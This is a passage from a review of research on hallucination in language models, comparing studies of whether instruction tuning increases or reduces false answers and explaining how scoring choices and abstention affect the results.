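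The questions in this study were unanswerable because of how they were written or what the passage left out. A question about an unfamiliar person's birthday is different because it has an answer that the model never learned. The study also didn't test base models, so it can't show whether these components formed during pretraining or later.

### Fewer hallucinations or more after instruction tuning

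Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning makes false answers more common. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared base models with their tuned versions on two datasets. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and FaithDial contains dialogues in which a reply must stick to a supplied text. They concluded that tuning reduces hallucinations. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, concluded the opposite from a set of medical tests.

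The choice of models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both studies included Llama 2 at three sizes, with and without chat tuning. Med-HALT's results also differ by task. The table shows accuracy before and after tuning.

| Model | Fake questions | None of the above | Checking a suggested answer | Recalling articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.7 / 22.0 | 69.5 / 31.1 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 10.9 |
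| Llama-2-13B | 89.5 / 21.5 | 74.4 / 33.4 | 1.7 / 8.0 | 9.9 / 20.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 / 5.5 | 77.5 / 15.0 | 42.2 / 13.3 | 8.0 / 13.1 |
| Falcon-40B | 99.9 / 99.4 | 58.7 / 55.7 | 18.7 / 1.1 | 30.4 / 30.4 |
| MPT-7B | 48.5 / 22.6 | 19.9 / 24.3 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 25.1 / 19.7 |

The largest drops after tuning are in the Llama 2 models' scores on fake questions and "none of the above" questions. The fake questions were nonsense, such as one about a biopsy of a mermaid, and the correct choice was "I do not know". The tuned Llama-2-70B almost never chose it. All three Llama 2 models improved in the last column, where they had to supply the title or link of a medical article.

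Part of the decline came from formatting errors. Med-HALT required replies in JSON, and Pal and colleagues counted malformed ones as failures. The tuned Llama-2-70B gave malformed replies to 41.1% of the questions about a suggested answer, enough to account for its whole decline on that test. It did so on 24.9% of the "none of the above" questions, which could explain less than half of its decline there. None of its replies to the fake questions were malformed, so that decline must have another cause.

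The base models' high scores may not reflect caution either. As in the R-Tuning tests, a model that declined every time would score 100% on the fake questions. Some models also seem to have given stock replies in the article tests. Falcon-40B scored exactly 40.46% on three of the four, and MPT-7B got the same figure on one. Real recall would be very unlikely to produce identical scores. It is likely that the models kept giving a fixed reply such as "Unknown", which the prompts allowed, and that the scoring accepted it for the same share of articles each time.

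Kulkarni and colleagues' scoring could favour tuned models for a related reason. Their judge model chose one of five descriptions for each reply, and a reply counted as hallucination only if it added to the reference answers or contradicted them. A reply that declines to answer does neither. The researchers noticed that Gemma models often abstained, which improved their scores from the judge but lowered their scores for similarity to the reference text. They report whether differences were statistically significant but not how much hallucination fell. Two of their nine measures showed no significant change on FaithDial.

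An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a base model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 wrongly. After tuning, it answers 35 correctly and 35 wrongly, and declines 30. A researcher who counts false answers would call the tuning a success because they fell by 25, while one who counts correct answers would call it a failure because they fell by 5.

Recent evidence suggests that tuning can reduce recall. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, tested Gemma 3 27B on facts such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. About a fifth of the questions had no answer, for example because the person was still alive, and an empty reply to these earned full marks. The base model scored 0.684 and the tuned version 0.568.

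These scores come from two systems with different prompts. In the base model's system, a program also sampled 64 to 256 replies and left the answer empty if none recurred often enough, so the model did not have to abstain by itself. In a more closely matched comparison, both versions received the same kind of unfinished sentence about the areas of 100 places. The base model's most frequent answer was correct for 88% of the places, and the tuned model's for 58%.

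The gap varied widely between models. When Khalil and Mourad compared base models with tuned versions in their chat format, the base version led by 35 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but by only 8 for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo. "Instruction tuning" covers many different datasets and methods, so there is no reason to expect it to affect every model the same way.

Ivgi and colleagues' lists support this too. Most tuned models repeated themselves less and invented more than their base versions, but Llama 3 70B gave fewer items of every kind after tuning because it stopped early or changed the subject. When the researchers told tuned models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them invented more than before.

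Differences in tasks and scoring therefore explain much of the conflict, and differences in tuning methods probably explain some of the rest. Measuring each contribution would require giving the same pairs of models both kinds of test and counting correct, false and declined answers separately.

### Tracing a habit to the training data

Even a precise measure of a model's behaviour wouldn't show which training text caused it. GPT-5.5 may fill in required fields because records on the web usually have a value in every field. It may also have learned this from tuning examples of completed forms, or from reinforcement learning that rewarded valid JSON. Usman attributes the differences between the Claude models to training choices, but he tested only their replies and could not compare their training data.

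Comparisons between model families are also inconclusive. Qwen's developers included instruction data in the pretraining of earlier Qwen models, and Qwen 3.5 9B gave the fewest wrongly committed answers in Nguyen and colleagues' study. This result does not show that such data are harmless, because the Qwen and Gemma models also differ in web text, size and tuning.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show that later training changed a habit, but not where the base model's habits came from. The Pythia models all learned from essentially the same text, so researchers can use them to study the effects of model size and training length, but not the effect of changing the corpus.
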